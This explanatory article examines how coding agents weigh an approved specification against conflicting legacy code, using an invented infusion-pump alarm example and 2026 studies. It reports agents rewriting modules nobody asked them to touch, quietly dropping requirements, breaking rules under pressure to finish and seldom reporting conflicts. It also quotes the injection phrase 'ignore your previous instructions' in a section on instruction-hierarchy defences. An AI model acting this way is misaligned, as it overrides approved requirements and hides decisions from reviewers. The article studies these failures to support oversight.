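# Keeping coding agents to the authoritative specification when existing code disagrees

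## What makes a specification the authority over existing code?

A specification is a written statement of what a piece of software must do, and the source code is the program text that should do it. In most projects that have existed for a while, the two disagree somewhat, and whoever changes the software has to decide which to follow. Until recently that person was a programmer, who could ask a colleague. Increasingly it is a coding agent, a language model that reads files, edits code and runs commands through tools to finish a software task. An agent can also ask, but it can instead pick one source and finish the task without mentioning the disagreement.

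Legacy code, meaning any implementation that exists before a change, however recent, has an advantage because it runs. Requirements documents and diagrams go out of date, and programmers often write the tests afterwards, so the code becomes what *Spec-Driven Development* (2026) calls "the de facto truth of the system". A manager who wants to know whether the system meets its requirements then has to find somebody to reconstruct them from the program. If a specification outranks the code, it must do so for some reason other than accuracy, because specifications often don't describe the system accurately.

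### Requirements, tests and two kinds of checking

Medical device regulators have had to define the basic words with some care. In FDA's *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, a requirement is "any need or expectation for a system or for its software". A specification is "a document that states requirements", usually along with the means of checking that the product conforms. (FDA has since replaced the regulation behind the guidance, with effect from February 2026, but the definitions remain ordinary engineering usage.)

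The implementation is the code that carries out the requirements. A test runs that code on chosen inputs and compares the output with an expected result. FDA wants the expected result to come from the specification before anyone runs the test. For many real tests, though, a programmer runs the old function and writes its answer into the test as the expected result. Engineers call this a characterization test. It is good at catching accidental changes, but it can only show that the code still does what it did before.

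Verification checks whether the team built the software as specified, while validation checks whether the team specified the right thing for the people who will use it. The textbook *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* quotes Barry Boehm's 1984 version of the distinction, in which verification is "am I building the product right?" and validation is "am I building the right product?" Because verification takes the specification as given, a program can pass it while reproducing the specification's mistakes.

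A coding agent can usually read the materials for verification because they are in the repository, the project's version-controlled collection of files. The materials for validation are mostly outside it, for example in what nurses do at the bedside or in a file of complaints.

### Approval and a fixed version

A project's authoritative specification is the version-controlled statement of required behaviour that the project has declared binding. Someone with the authority to do so has approved a particular version, and nobody may change that version without new approval. Engineers call such a version a baseline.

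*Configuration Management Processes*, from CMS, the US agency that runs Medicare, describes the usual process for changing a baseline. Someone who wants a change files a change request naming the item, the reason and the affected baseline. Stakeholders assess the effects on interfaces, security, cost and schedule. A board then approves, rejects or defers the request, and the baseline changes only if the board approves. NASA's *Systems Engineering Handbook* has the same rule, and the approved current baseline is the starting point for the next change.

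Version control alone does only half of this, because it preserves versions without showing which one was approved. Git, the tool most programmers use to record successive states of their files, stores each state as a fixed commit. A commit can therefore serve as a baseline, but CMS points out that not every commit is one. A draft specification with a complete history is still a draft. Approval alone is not enough either if five edited copies of the approved document are in circulation and nobody can tell the agent which one the board saw.

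Teams baseline code and tests as well as specifications. CMS lists code among the items to control, and FDA asks for controls that keep the approved versions of specifications, source code and test suites in step with each other. So approval alone does not rank the specification above the code. The specification ranks higher because, in the normal order of work, reviewers approve the code for meeting the specification, not the other way round. If the two turn out to disagree, only the code's approval rested on a false premise. A project can make the old behaviour binding instead, and some have good reason to, but somebody has to decide that and write it down.

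The wording of a text and its place in the project don't settle whether it has authority over the code. For example, agent software gives the model project files such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md as instructions at the start of a session. A typical line in these files is "Use print() for progress messages". It is worded as an order, but Xu and Wu (2026) point out in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* that such a line may only record how the code looked when someone wrote it.

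They cite a survey of 441 company repositories in which 73.8% of AI configuration files had gone in once and never changed, and a check of 356 public repositories that found references to vanished code in the instruction files of 23.0%. At the software company Supabase, a file for agents still had the dashboard on version 18 of the React web library, with version 19 patterns off limits, for 13 days after the team had moved to version 19. Conversely, a limit in a plain table in an appendix, with no "must" anywhere near it, binds everyone if the board approved the appendix. (Models do rank text partly by the channel it arrives through, but that ranking is independent of who approved what.)

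Existing code is current, but Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) note in *Precedent or Intent?* that it shows what earlier developers chose and rarely why. A developer may have written a chain of if-else statements instead of a lookup table to meet a requirement since forgotten, or just out of personal taste. An agent that has only the code cannot tell whether such a choice was required.

### A pump alarm that waits too long

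An infusion pump delivers fluids such as drugs or nutrients into a patient's body at a controlled rate, and some pumps sound an alarm if the tubing blocks. FDA's *White Paper* (2010) on these devices lists software defects among the most common reported problems, including pumps that failed to activate their pre-programmed alarms. Late alarms can also matter. In October 2026, a news report, *FDA Early Alert Issued After Cardinal Health Updates Instructions for Presource Packs* (2026), relayed a warning that certain infusion sets could delay blockage alarms, among other faults, with newborns and critically ill patients most at risk. In that case the cause was the tubing, not the software.

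Requirements for such a pump are written as numbered sentences. *Open PCA System Requirements* (2020), teaching material from Kansas State University's SAnToS group, includes the requirement that the pump "shall detect downstream occlusion", meaning a blockage between the pump and the patient. Other requirements set time limits, such as an alarm when the flow stays too far above the prescribed basal rate for more than five minutes.

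In an invented example, a pump maker's approved specification requires the blockage alarm to sound within 10 seconds of a blockage (requirement ALM-7). The existing function waits 30 seconds, and the existing test simulates a blocked line and passes only if the alarm starts at 30 seconds. The company asks a coding agent to port the alarm module to its next pump. The task description does not mention the discrepancy because nobody has noticed it. This is a source conflict, which means that the agent has access to two sources and no single module can satisfy both.

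Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the documentation for one such agent, divides the work into gathering context, taking action and verifying results. On the pump task, the agent would then search the repository for the alarm module, read the files it finds, write the new version, run the tests and repair whatever fails. These steps run in a loop, which Bolin (2026) describes for OpenAI's agent Codex in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*. The software around the model sends it a prompt, and the model replies with a request to use a tool, such as one that prints a file. The software runs the tool, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model produces a message reporting on the work to the user.

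The model therefore works from whatever text has accumulated in the prompt. If neither a search nor an instruction adds the specification, ALM-7 has no effect on the model's work. When the prompt nears its maximum length in a long session, the software condenses it into a summary, and Anthropic warns that this may drop detailed instructions from early in the conversation.

Suppose the agent follows the old function. This is a plausible reading of the task, since a port normally preserves behaviour. The new module waits 30 seconds, the old test passes, and the agent reports that it has ported the module and that all tests pass. The report is true, but the new pump's alarm sounds 20 seconds later than the specification allows.

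If the agent follows ALM-7 instead, the alarm sounds within 10 seconds and the old test fails. The agent can leave the test failing and explain why, or it can change the expected value to 10 and cite the requirement. Either is defensible if the agent mentions it in its report, because a reviewer who sees only a changed number can't easily tell whether the agent was following the requirement or just trying to make the test pass.

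Following the test produces the same 30-second alarm as copying the function, but the error is less obvious. The agent may read the specification, write 10, run the old test, see it fail and then change the code until it passes. The test may not be a second, independent source for 30, because whoever wrote it may well have taken the number from the function.

The old module's service record also gives it little authority over the specification. NASA tells its engineers that a reused product must meet the verification and validation requirements of the system it is going into, and not to rely on its "pedigree" in another system. But changing 30 to 10 could also introduce a defect. When FDA analysed 3,140 device recalls from 1992 to 1998, it attributed 242 to software failures, and 192 of those to defects introduced by changes made after the product's first release.

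### Which source is wrong

Approval makes a specification binding, but people approve mistakes, so 10 may still be the wrong number. In *Measuring LLM Trust Allocation Across Conflicting Software Artifacts*, Ulfat, Sabit and Hossain (2026) assume that no source is authoritative in itself, since documentation may be stale and code may be faulty. They therefore built test cases with faults planted in the documentation of Java methods, in the code, or in both. Their assumption is a sensible starting point for working out which source is correct, but it doesn't settle which one the team must follow in the meantime. The right action also depends on how the disagreement came about.

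| State of the conflict | How it could arise in the invented pump | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The code is wrong | A developer raised the wait to 30 seconds while debugging and never put it back | Change the code and the test to 10 seconds, and look into pumps already in use |
| The specification is out of date | Nurses reported constant false alarms, the team settled on 30 seconds, and nobody updated ALM-7 | File a change request for ALM-7; 10 seconds binds until the board approves it |
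| Both are wrong | The new pump is for newborns, and clinicians need the alarm within 5 seconds | Go back to validation, settle the number, then change specification, code and test |
| The specification is silent | The old code repeats the alarm two minutes after a nurse mutes it, and no requirement covers this | Find out whether anyone depends on the repeat, then make it a requirement or remove it |

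In the repository, a coding error and an outdated requirement can look the same, with a 10 in one file and a 30 in two others. An old commit message might explain the 30. If none does, an agent that builds to ALM-7 and reports the conflict leaves the decision with the people who own it, while one that copies the 30 without reporting the conflict in effect amends the specification without asking the board. The regulation behind the FDA guidance required manufacturers to have a mechanism for addressing incomplete, ambiguous or conflicting requirements. For an agent, that means at least having someone to send the question to.

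If the specification and the code are both wrong, following either one produces faulty software. In *Bootstrapping Coding Agents*, Monperrus (2026) argues that the specification should be the "artifact of record", with code that a team can regenerate at any time. He accepts that errors in the specification then spread to every implementation. His evidence is a 926-word specification from which Claude Code built a small coding agent. That agent then built a second version of itself from the same specification.

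Monperrus also advises treating behaviour that the specification does not describe as intentionally undefined. This works for a new program whose whole specification takes five minutes to read. On the pump, it would let the agent drop the repeat alarm, which an earlier developer may have added after a nurse muted the first one and got called away. If nobody wrote that down, the old code is the only record of it, and the alarm's absence from the specification is weak evidence that it does not matter.

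## Why does an agent give one source more weight than another?

When a coding agent starts writing the new alarm module, its prompt may contain the task, the project's instruction file, requirement ALM-7, the old function and the old test. The agent software labels each piece by its source, and developers train models to use those labels when instructions conflict.

### How each source reaches the model

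A model's input is a list of messages, and each message has a role. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its published rules for model behavior, defines five roles. System messages come from OpenAI, developer messages from whoever built the application, and user messages from the person using it. Assistant messages are the model's own earlier output, and tool messages hold what a program returned. The application sets the role, so text inside a file can't change it.

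On the pump task, the system prompt comes first. The maker of the agent software writes it, and it mostly covers general working habits. In the *Codex Prompting Guide*, OpenAI says the most critical parts of its standard prompt cover autonomy and persistence, codebase exploration, tool use and frontend quality. The agent also receives descriptions of the available tools in a system or developer message.

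According to Xu and Wu, Claude Code inserts its instruction file, CLAUDE.md, into a user message directly after the system prompt, prefaced by a statement that these instructions override any default behaviour. Codex CLI, the command-line version of OpenAI's agent, also puts its instruction file, AGENTS.md, in a user message, inside a tag labelled INSTRUCTIONS but without that preface. Both can also load a personal file that applies to all of a user's projects, which they place before the project's file in the same message.

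The agent then receives the request to port the alarm module. Unless the request includes the text of ALM-7 and the old function, both arrive later as tool messages, when the agent opens the files.

Instruction files can also contradict each other. Xu and Wu report that Claude Code's documentation explains how the agent handles conflicts between two instruction files, but not conflicts between an instruction file and the code. The documentation recommends that users periodically review their files and remove outdated lines, which works only if someone notices that a line is outdated. OpenAI's general rule is that an instruction in a later message replaces a conflicting one at the same level. This puts the task ahead of AGENTS.md, but it doesn't clearly settle a conflict between two files in the same message.

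### Why instructions outrank tool output

The ranking of roles began as a defence against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides a command such as "ignore your previous instructions" in a web page or a file. A model that treats all text alike may obey it. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace et al., 2024) compared the models of the time to an operating system that runs every instruction in kernel mode, with full access to the machine. It proposed privilege levels for instructions, like those in real operating systems, so that a model would defer to the more privileged instruction when two conflict. The original order, from most to least privileged, was system, user, tool. OpenAI later added the developer role between system and user.

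Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, write the rule as a procedure. Start with B₀, the set of all possible responses, and go through the roles from system down to tool. If Cᵢ is the set of responses that satisfy the instructions of role i, then

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if at least one response is in both sets, and otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁.

A model should follow a lower-ranked instruction only if it can also obey every instruction ranked above it. If the user asks for an alarm to sound within 10 seconds and a file contains a command to make it wait 30, no response satisfies both, so the model should ignore the file's command and keep the user's 10-second limit.

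The OpenAI team trained this behaviour on simple tasks, each with a high-priority instruction and a short Python program that checked whether a response obeyed it. Typical instructions were to answer in valid JSON or never to reveal a PIN. A second model wrote a lower-priority message meant to make the model in training break the instruction, tried it on that model and revised it based on the result. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the model in training for responses that passed the check.

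After this training, GPT-5-Mini's average score on 16 tests of the hierarchy rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. On OpenAI's internal test of commands injected into an agent's work, its score rose from 44% to 100%. In ordinary conversation, its win rate against the older o1 fell slightly, from 71% to 66%.

Guo and colleagues kept the tasks easy so that a failure would reflect the conflict and not the difficulty of the work. That makes sense for security. But a PIN task is very different from a requirement and a function that disagree about a number, because the old function, which waits 30 seconds, contains no command to the agent.

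Xu and Wu argue that training against prompt injection still carries over to this conflict, so agents follow an instruction file over the code because the code is only tool output. In their experiment, agents mostly followed outdated instruction files over the existing code. This fits their explanation but doesn't isolate the cause, because they never delivered the same instruction through a different channel. A human contractor with no such training might also follow a written house rule over the conventions in the existing code.

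### What the Model Spec says about files

OpenAI's rules place tool messages and quoted text at the lowest level, "No Authority". The model should treat any instructions in them as information, unless a higher-ranking instruction delegates authority to them.

Applied strictly, this would make a coding agent rather useless, since teams write much of what they want in their files. The October 2025 version therefore says that users may delegate authority implicitly. When someone asks a coding assistant to implement a feature, the model should act in line with AGENTS and README files and relevant code comments, judging which instructions the user would want it to follow. An AGENTS.md file in the current directory deserves more trust than a "stuff.txt" in a downloads folder, and a random web page deserves none.

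The model should ignore instructions in tool output that are clearly unrelated to the task, and follow those that are clearly intended and low risk. If an instruction might be intended but could have serious side effects, the model should ask. Otherwise, it should make its best guess and state the assumption prominently in its final answer. An agent that did this on the pump task would at least mention the 10 and the 30.

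OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record further updates to the Model Spec in December 2025 and August 2026 but list no change to this rule in either. However, OpenAI says in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that its production models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec's rules. One reason is that training can lag behind the text, and another is that a model may generalize from its training in unintended ways.

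### A requirement that arrives as tool output

If the agent finds ALM-7 by searching the repository, the requirement arrives as tool output, just as the old function does. The procedure in *IH-Challenge* ranks one role against another, so it gives no reason to favor the requirement over the function when both have the same role. This is an inference from how files are delivered and how roles are ranked, not a measured result.

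A line in AGENTS.md saying "Blockage alarms wait 30 seconds" would outrank both, whether or not a board had approved it.

Implicit delegation doesn't reliably settle which source the agent should follow, because it extends to code comments. If the old function has the comment "30 s, do not shorten", the agent has grounds for following either the comment or the requirements document. Even if the two have equal standing, a model may well prefer a file with "Approved requirements" at the top. But that preference depends on how the model reads the two files, so it is less reliable than an explicit instruction.

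Under OpenAI's rules, the more dependable approach is to delegate authority to the specification explicitly. A user can write in the task: "Build to requirements/alarms.md. Where the old code differs, follow the requirements and report the difference." The requirements file still arrives as tool output, but the agent now has a user instruction to follow it. The same instruction in AGENTS.md should also work, as long as nothing in the task contradicts it.

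A direct test would put the same requirement in the task, the instruction file and a document the agent has to open, in turn, with the same contradicting function each time. Instruction-hierarchy benchmarks have a different purpose. IHEval (2025) covers tool outputs, but *IH-Benchmark* (2026) points out that IHEval's tool calls and their results were written in advance. The model therefore never decides which file to open, whereas a coding agent must.

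### Nearby code and remembered code

Roles only matter for text that competes as an instruction. Two other influences work without any instruction, and both can favour the old behaviour.

One reason is imitation. A language model generates text by continuing what is already in its prompt. Suppose the agent has opened six alarm functions, and each starts a timer, waits 30 seconds and calls the same sound routine. The agent is likely to write a seventh the same way. Usually the team wants this, since new code should resemble the code around it. But the pattern includes the 30-second wait as well as the naming style, and a model that copies existing code can copy its faults too.

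The other source is memory. Models learn from large amounts of public source code, so they can write calls to a well-known library without opening it. Say the pump maker has modified a public timer library so that its wait function takes seconds, while the public version takes milliseconds. An agent writing from memory passes 10,000 to get ten seconds, and the alarm waits nearly three hours. Opening the modified library would expose the mistake, but the agent may see no reason to open a library it can already use. The remembered version isn't in the prompt, so it has no rank in the hierarchy.

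Role gives neither ALM-7 nor the old function priority, so the agent's tendency to imitate existing code could lead it to choose 30. The word "port" and the old test also favour 30. An agent that chooses 10 without being told to follow the requirements does so despite all three influences.

### Following a rule or doing it anyway

These habits also make it harder to measure whether an agent follows instructions, because an agent told to write tests might have written them anyway. In *Harness-IF*, Huang, Que and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish following instructions from habit. They collected 642 rules of the kind found in project files, contributor guides and tool descriptions, and built 60 coding tasks, each with several rounds of user requests and 25 to 35 rules. Twelve models did every task three times, and the researchers scored each applicable rule separately, using the files,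 logs and messages from the run.

To find out what agents do by default, the researchers ran tasks on nine models with a rule withheld. If at least five models agreed, the researchers labelled the rule as with the default, against it, or neutral. This evidence covers 287 of the rules, and many of the other labels rest on human curation. The researchers then computed accuracy for all rules and for just those labelled as against the default.

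All 12 models followed a smaller share of the rules that went against their defaults than of the rules overall. Claude Opus 4.7, the best of them, followed 85.9% of all rules and 78.6% of those that went against defaults. The mean drop was 5.8 percentage points, but the rules against defaults make up about half of the overall score, so the gap between them and the remaining rules is roughly 12 points. The models still followed about 72% of the rules against their defaults, so a written instruction usually overrides a default.

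The exact percentages are uncertain because a language model, GPT-5.2, took part in 86.8% of the verdicts. When Huang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 judge a sample again, the two models agreed in only 62.1% of the comparable cases. The evidence for the direction of the effect is stronger. Among verdicts that a program could reach without a judge, the drop appeared for all 12 models and averaged 13 points.

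The researchers also looked at where a rule stood. In the main test they put each rule in one plausible place. A separate pilot set places against each other, with four pairs of incompatible style rules, nine older models and 916 runs. For each pair, the researchers swapped the two rules between places, so that an easier rule would not make its place look stronger. (A skill, in the table, is a reusable set of instructions for one kind of task.)

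| Place of the rule | Rules followed in the main test | Mean rank in direct conflicts (lower prevails) |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 73.6% | 2.22 |
| Project instruction file | 79.1% | 2.22 |
| User's request | 54.5% | 2.22 |
| Tool description | 83.1% | 3.78 |
| Skill description | 78.6% | 4.56 |

The middle column doesn't reliably show how much weight agents give each place, because different places held different rules. All the scored rules in user requests went against defaults, which probably explains much of the 54.5%. Agents followed most of the rules in skill descriptions, but when another place held the opposite rule, they tended to follow that one instead, so the columns need to be read separately.

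The pilot is better evidence about conflicts, but it covers only style, and only six of the nine models individually showed the full ordering. It supports using the instruction file or the task, rather than a tool or skill description, to state which source is binding.

The pilot's result fits the official hierarchy less well. System prompts should outrank user messages, but the two tied. Tool descriptions should also outrank user messages under OpenAI's scheme, since they arrive in a system or developer message, but they lost to them. Project files beat tool descriptions, which Xu and Wu cite as a sign that agents rank instructions above tool output. But an agent receives tool descriptions before it calls any tool, whereas tool output is what a call returns. The pilot did not test requirements documents or source files that an agent opens for itself.

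## What do agents do when a written rule contradicts the code?

In two studies from 2026, researchers planted contradictions between a written rule and the existing code and recorded which one coding agents followed. The agents nearly always followed the written rule, even when it was out of date. They may not follow ALM-7 as reliably, because it is an alarm requirement and most of the planted rules were coding conventions.

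### Missing facts and coherence debt

Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, began with missing information. An edit to one file is correct only if it agrees with facts in other places, such as the name of a function, the unit that a timer counts in or the limit in a requirement. The agent may have such a fact in its context, because it opened the right file or because someone put the fact in the prompt. Otherwise the model may remember it from training. The number of facts that an edit needs and that come from neither place is what Mohammadi and colleagues call its coherence debt:

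D(eᵢ) = |Cᵢ \ (Rᵢ ∪ K)|

Here eᵢ is one edit, Cᵢ is the set of facts it needs, Rᵢ is the set of facts in the context when the agent writes, and K is the set of facts in the model's memory. The backslash removes from Cᵢ every fact that is in the context or memory, and the bars count the facts left. Suppose the new alarm function needs the 10-second limit, the unit used by the pump maker's modified timer library, and the name of the sound routine. An agent that has read ALM-7 and the sound module but never opened the timer library has a debt of 1, because it is missing the unit.

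To measure the effect of such a debt, the researchers built tasks with eight groups of files. Each group depended on one secret number and supported four tests. With zero, two, four, six or eight numbers missing, the median run passed 32, 24, 16, 8 and 0 tests, so each missing number caused only the four tests that depended on it to fail. When a number was present, its position made no difference, even if it appeared 128,000 characters before the edit.

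With all eight numbers missing, the useful response is to say so and stop. How often agents did this varied enormously.

| Model and agent software | Runs in which the agent said it was blocked |
|---|---|
| Opus, Claude Code | 8 of 8 |
| Fable, Claude Code | 6 of 8 |
| Sonnet, Claude Code | 2 of 8 |
| Haiku, Claude Code | 1 of 8 |
| GPT-5, Codex CLI | 0 of 8 |
| GLM-5.2, opencode | 0 of 6 |

In the other 29 runs the agent continued anyway, and in three of them, all with Haiku, it created a missing file itself. The groups are small, though another 96 runs with Haiku gave a similar rate of 13.5%. Mohammadi and colleagues attribute the differences to the models. The four Claude rows support this because they all use the same agent software, but the two zeros at the bottom could be due to either the model or its software.

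An agent that never finds ALM-7 is worse off than these agents were, because the old function supplies a number. Nothing looks missing, so even a model that reliably reports gaps has little reason to stop.

Models can also rely on their memory instead of a fact in the context. When the researchers renamed symbols in Pydantic, a popular Python library, the models used only the new name for 30% of the symbols when five names were changed, and for 18% when ten were. They often used the old name or mixed the two. Coherence debt does not capture this, because it counts only whether a fact is covered. Once an agent has read both ALM-7 and the old function, the limit is covered and the debt is zero, but the alarm may still wait 30 seconds.

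### A written standard against working code

Mohammadi and colleagues gave a coding agent a workspace in which the written rules and the existing code disagreed. A file called STYLE.md stated ten engineering rules, such as storing money as whole cents and attaching a time zone to every timestamp. Existing modules broke four of the rules in some trials and all ten in others. The agent had to write a series of new handlers, functions that each process one kind of request. For each decision on which the rules and the existing code disagreed, a script checked which of the two the agent's code matched.

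In all 39 trials, the agent followed the standard on every contested decision. The trials covered three models in one agent program and a second program built differently. The standard required whole cents, which competent programmers prefer anyway, so the researchers also swapped the sources, so that the standard demanded the worse practice and the code showed the better one. The agents still followed the standard, dividing money into fractional amounts and using a clock without time zones, so a preference for good practice can't explain the results.

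A further comparison measured the effect of a bad standard. The existing code showed the better practice throughout, and ten trials in each condition produced 3,385 decisions. Agents chose the better form in 100% of decisions when the standard agreed with the code, 33% when there was no standard, and 0% when the standard required the worse form. Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that deleting an outdated convention file is better than leaving it in place. The 33% result also suggests that agents imitate nearby code less faithfully than one might expect, even when no document contradicts it.

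These results have two weaknesses as evidence about authority. First, the conflict experiment was not among the predictions the researchers fixed in advance, and they acknowledge that it does not separate the standard's authority from its written form or from the order in which agents read things. Second, the tasks in the three-way comparison told agents to reread the standard, so the 100% and the 0% show what agents do with a document that the task points to. The first version of the condition without a standard also contained this instruction, and the researchers rebuilt it for that reason. The 39 conflict trials used the same kind of workspace, so the instruction may have influenced them too.

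### Forty projects with an outdated instruction file

Xu and Wu put their rules in the instruction file and also recorded whether agents noticed the contradiction. Each of their 40 small Python projects had three to eight modules, tests that all passed and a request for a new feature. To write the feature, the agent had to choose four or five times between the convention the code used throughout and the one the instruction file prescribed.

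The projects covered 16 kinds of choice. Some were matters of style, such as whether to use print or logging for status messages, while others changed what the program does, such as how it stores amounts of money or signals an error. For each kind, the option required by the rule in some projects was the one used by the code in others, so a model's own preference could not favour the rule or the code overall. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Codex CLI with GPT-6 Sol each did every project twice under each of two conditions, for a total of 320 runs.

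In the ordinary condition, 649 of 720 choices (90.1%) followed the instruction file, and 4.2% followed the code. Claude Code mentioned the conflict in its final reply in 79 of its 80 runs, yet 86.2% of its choices in those runs followed the file. One reply listed existing modules whose conventions "go against CLAUDE.md", as though the code were at fault.

Codex CLI mentioned the conflict in only 2 of 80 runs. In 20 runs it rewrote existing code to match the file, removing a median of 198 lines from nine files. In one project it replaced an enumeration, a fixed set of named values, with plain strings, and the original tests could no longer import it. When Xu and Wu restored the original tests, they failed in 17 of the 20 runs. On the pump, a rewrite like this would change modules that nobody had asked the agent to touch.

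Claude Code was more reluctant when a rule concerned money or configuration. It obeyed those rules less than half the time, perhaps because mistakes there have more obvious consequences. That reluctance is not a dependable safeguard, since Mohammadi and colleagues did not see it with money.

Whether the agents behaved badly is also debatable. Xu and Wu treat CLAUDE.md as outdated, but a team that had just decided to move from print to logging would have much the same repository if it updated that file first. An agent that sees a rule contradicted by nine modules can't tell from these alone whether the rule is old or new. Given that uncertainty, it is reasonable to follow the rule and report the conflict, as Claude Code did, but not to rewrite the nine modules without being asked.

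### One sentence that reverses the choice

In the other condition, Xu and Wu added a sentence to the user's personal instruction file, which applies to every project. The sentence told the agent to "follow the conventions used in the existing code" wherever code and documentation disagreed, and to list each inconsistency in its final reply.

| | Claude Code, without | Claude Code, with | Codex CLI, without | Codex CLI, with |
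|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices that followed the code | 7.5% | 94.4% | 0.8% | 88.3% |
| Runs that named the conflict | 79 of 80 | 80 of 80 | 2 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
| Runs that rewrote existing code | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Runs in which tests passed | 100% | 100% | 78.8% | 100% |

Across the two agents, the share of choices that followed the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%. The outdated file was still there, unchanged, so the agents' preference for it was easy to override. Codex CLI reported conflicts in every run once the instructions required it, so it could detect them even though it had not reported them before. Xu and Wu did not test the two halves of the sentence separately, so it isn't clear how much the requirement to report contributed to the change in the code.

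Placing the sentence before the project's rules in the same message may have helped. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave conflicting instructions to 14 open-weight models. When two conflicting instructions were in the same message, the models followed the first in 72% to 95% of the replies that followed either one. When the instructions were in separate messages, that share fell by 20 to 61 percentage points. The study included neither of Xu and Wu's models, and a sentence about precedence is not quite the same as a competing rule. Still, such a sentence may not work as well at the end of a project file.

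### Real repositories

The projects in both studies were synthetic. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) used three outdated lines from real repositories and got much less uniform results. In 732 runs, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 fixed planted bugs with the outdated line left unchanged, corrected or removed.

One line gave a test command for a folder that had since moved, and agents used the old path in 78 of 80 runs. Another gave instructions for adding a component in a folder that had also moved, and agents went to the old folder in 55 of 80 runs. The last gave the location of a file that none of the tasks needed, and no agent looked there in 84 runs. Whether an agent acts on a written line evidently depends on whether its task calls for the information in that line.

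A wrong path differs from a wrong convention because the repository exposes the error. Agents recovered in 130 of the 133 runs that used an old path, and they fixed the bug in nearly every run. But they mentioned the mismatch in their final replies in only 21 of those 133 runs, and they never corrected the instruction file. Sonnet 5.5 accounted for 17 of the 21 mentions, out of 71 runs in which it used an old path, whereas it named the conflict in 79 of 80 runs for Xu and Wu. An agent that has worked around a broken path may no longer think it worth mentioning, so a good reporting rate on one kind of conflict is weak evidence of a good rate on another.

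Mehtiyev and colleagues also qualify the advice to delete outdated files. Sonnet needed about 7.8 tool calls per run when the line giving the test command was wrong. Deleting the line left the agent to work out the command itself, and it needed the same number of calls. Correcting the line reduced the number to 5.8.

In everyday projects, agents also ignore many instructions altogether. In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) checked 2,053 instructions from real instruction files against later commits by agents. The agents had followed 54.4% of the instructions in every commit where they applied, and 37.3% in none. The individual verdicts are rough because a language model wrote the checking scripts, only 71.3% of the sampled scripts implemented their instruction correctly, and half of the instructions had three relevant commits or fewer. Most of these instructions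 may not have conflicted with any code, so the figures don't contradict Xu and Wu's 90.1%, but they are a reason not to treat 90.1% as the rate at which agents obey instruction files in general.

### From conventions to requirements

ALM-7 would be harder for an agent to follow than a convention, because building the pump to 10 seconds makes the old test fail. Neither conflict experiment required an agent to break an existing test to follow the written rule. In Xu and Wu's projects, new code that followed the outdated file still passed the tests, and every failing run was one in which Codex CLI had rewritten old modules.

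Some requirements take more effort to meet than writing print instead of logging. *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes agents that consider a design which meets a requirement and then settle for one that does not. In one task, a method had to repair the fields of a record that had failed to convert and leave the others alone. The model DeepSeek V4 Flash first planned to do this. It then chose a design that could overwrite the good fields, reasoning that this was "arguably not 'preserving', but likely acceptable", and failed two of the 69 tests. No existing code had contradicted the requirement, and the agent abandoned it while trying to solve a different problem.

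How a rule reaches the agent also matters. Xu and Wu's rules were in the instruction file, and at least some of Mohammadi and colleagues' tasks told the agent to read the standard. ALM-7 is in a requirements document that an agent may open only in passing or not at all. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of this difference in simulated office work. In each of its 97 scenarios, an agent could complete the user's request only by breaking a rule, for example by releasing a payment that still lacked a second signature. The rule was either in the user's request or in an internal document that the request pointed to.

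Twelve open models broke the rule in 4.7% of runs on average when the user had stated it, and in 32.2% when it was in the document. When the agents were also pressed to keep going until the task was done, the rates rose to 8.5% and 43.6%. Agents rarely broke a document rule under pressure because they hadn't seen it. In 98.3% of those violations, the rule had been shown to the agent before it first used a work tool. Without the pressure, six of the models broke document rules in at most 6.2% of runs, and the other six in at least half.

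Lee and colleagues studied a rule that conflicted with a goal rather than with existing code, but the pump task can easily take the same form. If the agent is told to "port the module and make sure all existing tests pass", it can reach that goal only by violating ALM-7. Their results are then probably a better guide than the 39 trials out of 39.

### Why the same sentence could harm the pump

Xu and Wu's sentence suits an outdated convention file because conventions exist mostly to keep code uniform. If nine modules use logging, then logging is the project's convention in practice, and a file that prescribes print describes it incorrectly. New code that matches the existing modules is also easier to maintain.

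The requirement ALM-7 is binding because a board approved it, so nine old functions that all wait 30 seconds would be nine defects. Xu and Wu make a similar distinction in their advice to makers of models. An agent should follow a rule such as "Run the tests before you commit", whereas it can check a description such as "We use print for progress messages" against the code. ALM-7 is a rule in this sense, so an agent should follow it.

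But their sentence covers a repository's documentation in general, so it does not make this distinction. An agent could reasonably count the requirements file as documentation and the 30-second wait as a convention. It would then be following the user's own instructions when it built the late alarm. The duty to report would limit the damage, because an agent that had opened both files should list both values, 10 and 30 seconds, in its final reply. A reviewer would still have to read that reply and act on it.

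The sentence also applies in more places than its author may remember. If a programmer adds it to a personal file while working on a web dashboard, it also applies when they work on the pump. Xu and Wu further suggest that makers of agent software could put a rule in the system prompt giving existing code precedence over the instruction file. If a pump maker's AGENTS.md says that approved requirements prevail over old code, this default rule would contradict it, and the system prompt officially outranks AGENTS.md.

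### The reverse sentence

The pump maker needs a sentence that gives the approved requirement precedence over the old code. As of early December 2026, no published experiment appears to have tested such a sentence. Xu and Wu's results make it plausible that one would work, since their agents followed an explicit statement of precedence even though it went against their usual choice. A sentence favouring the requirement would match the agents' usual preference for written rules. But it would also have to override failing tests and a request to port the code, which Xu and Wu's statement did not have to do.

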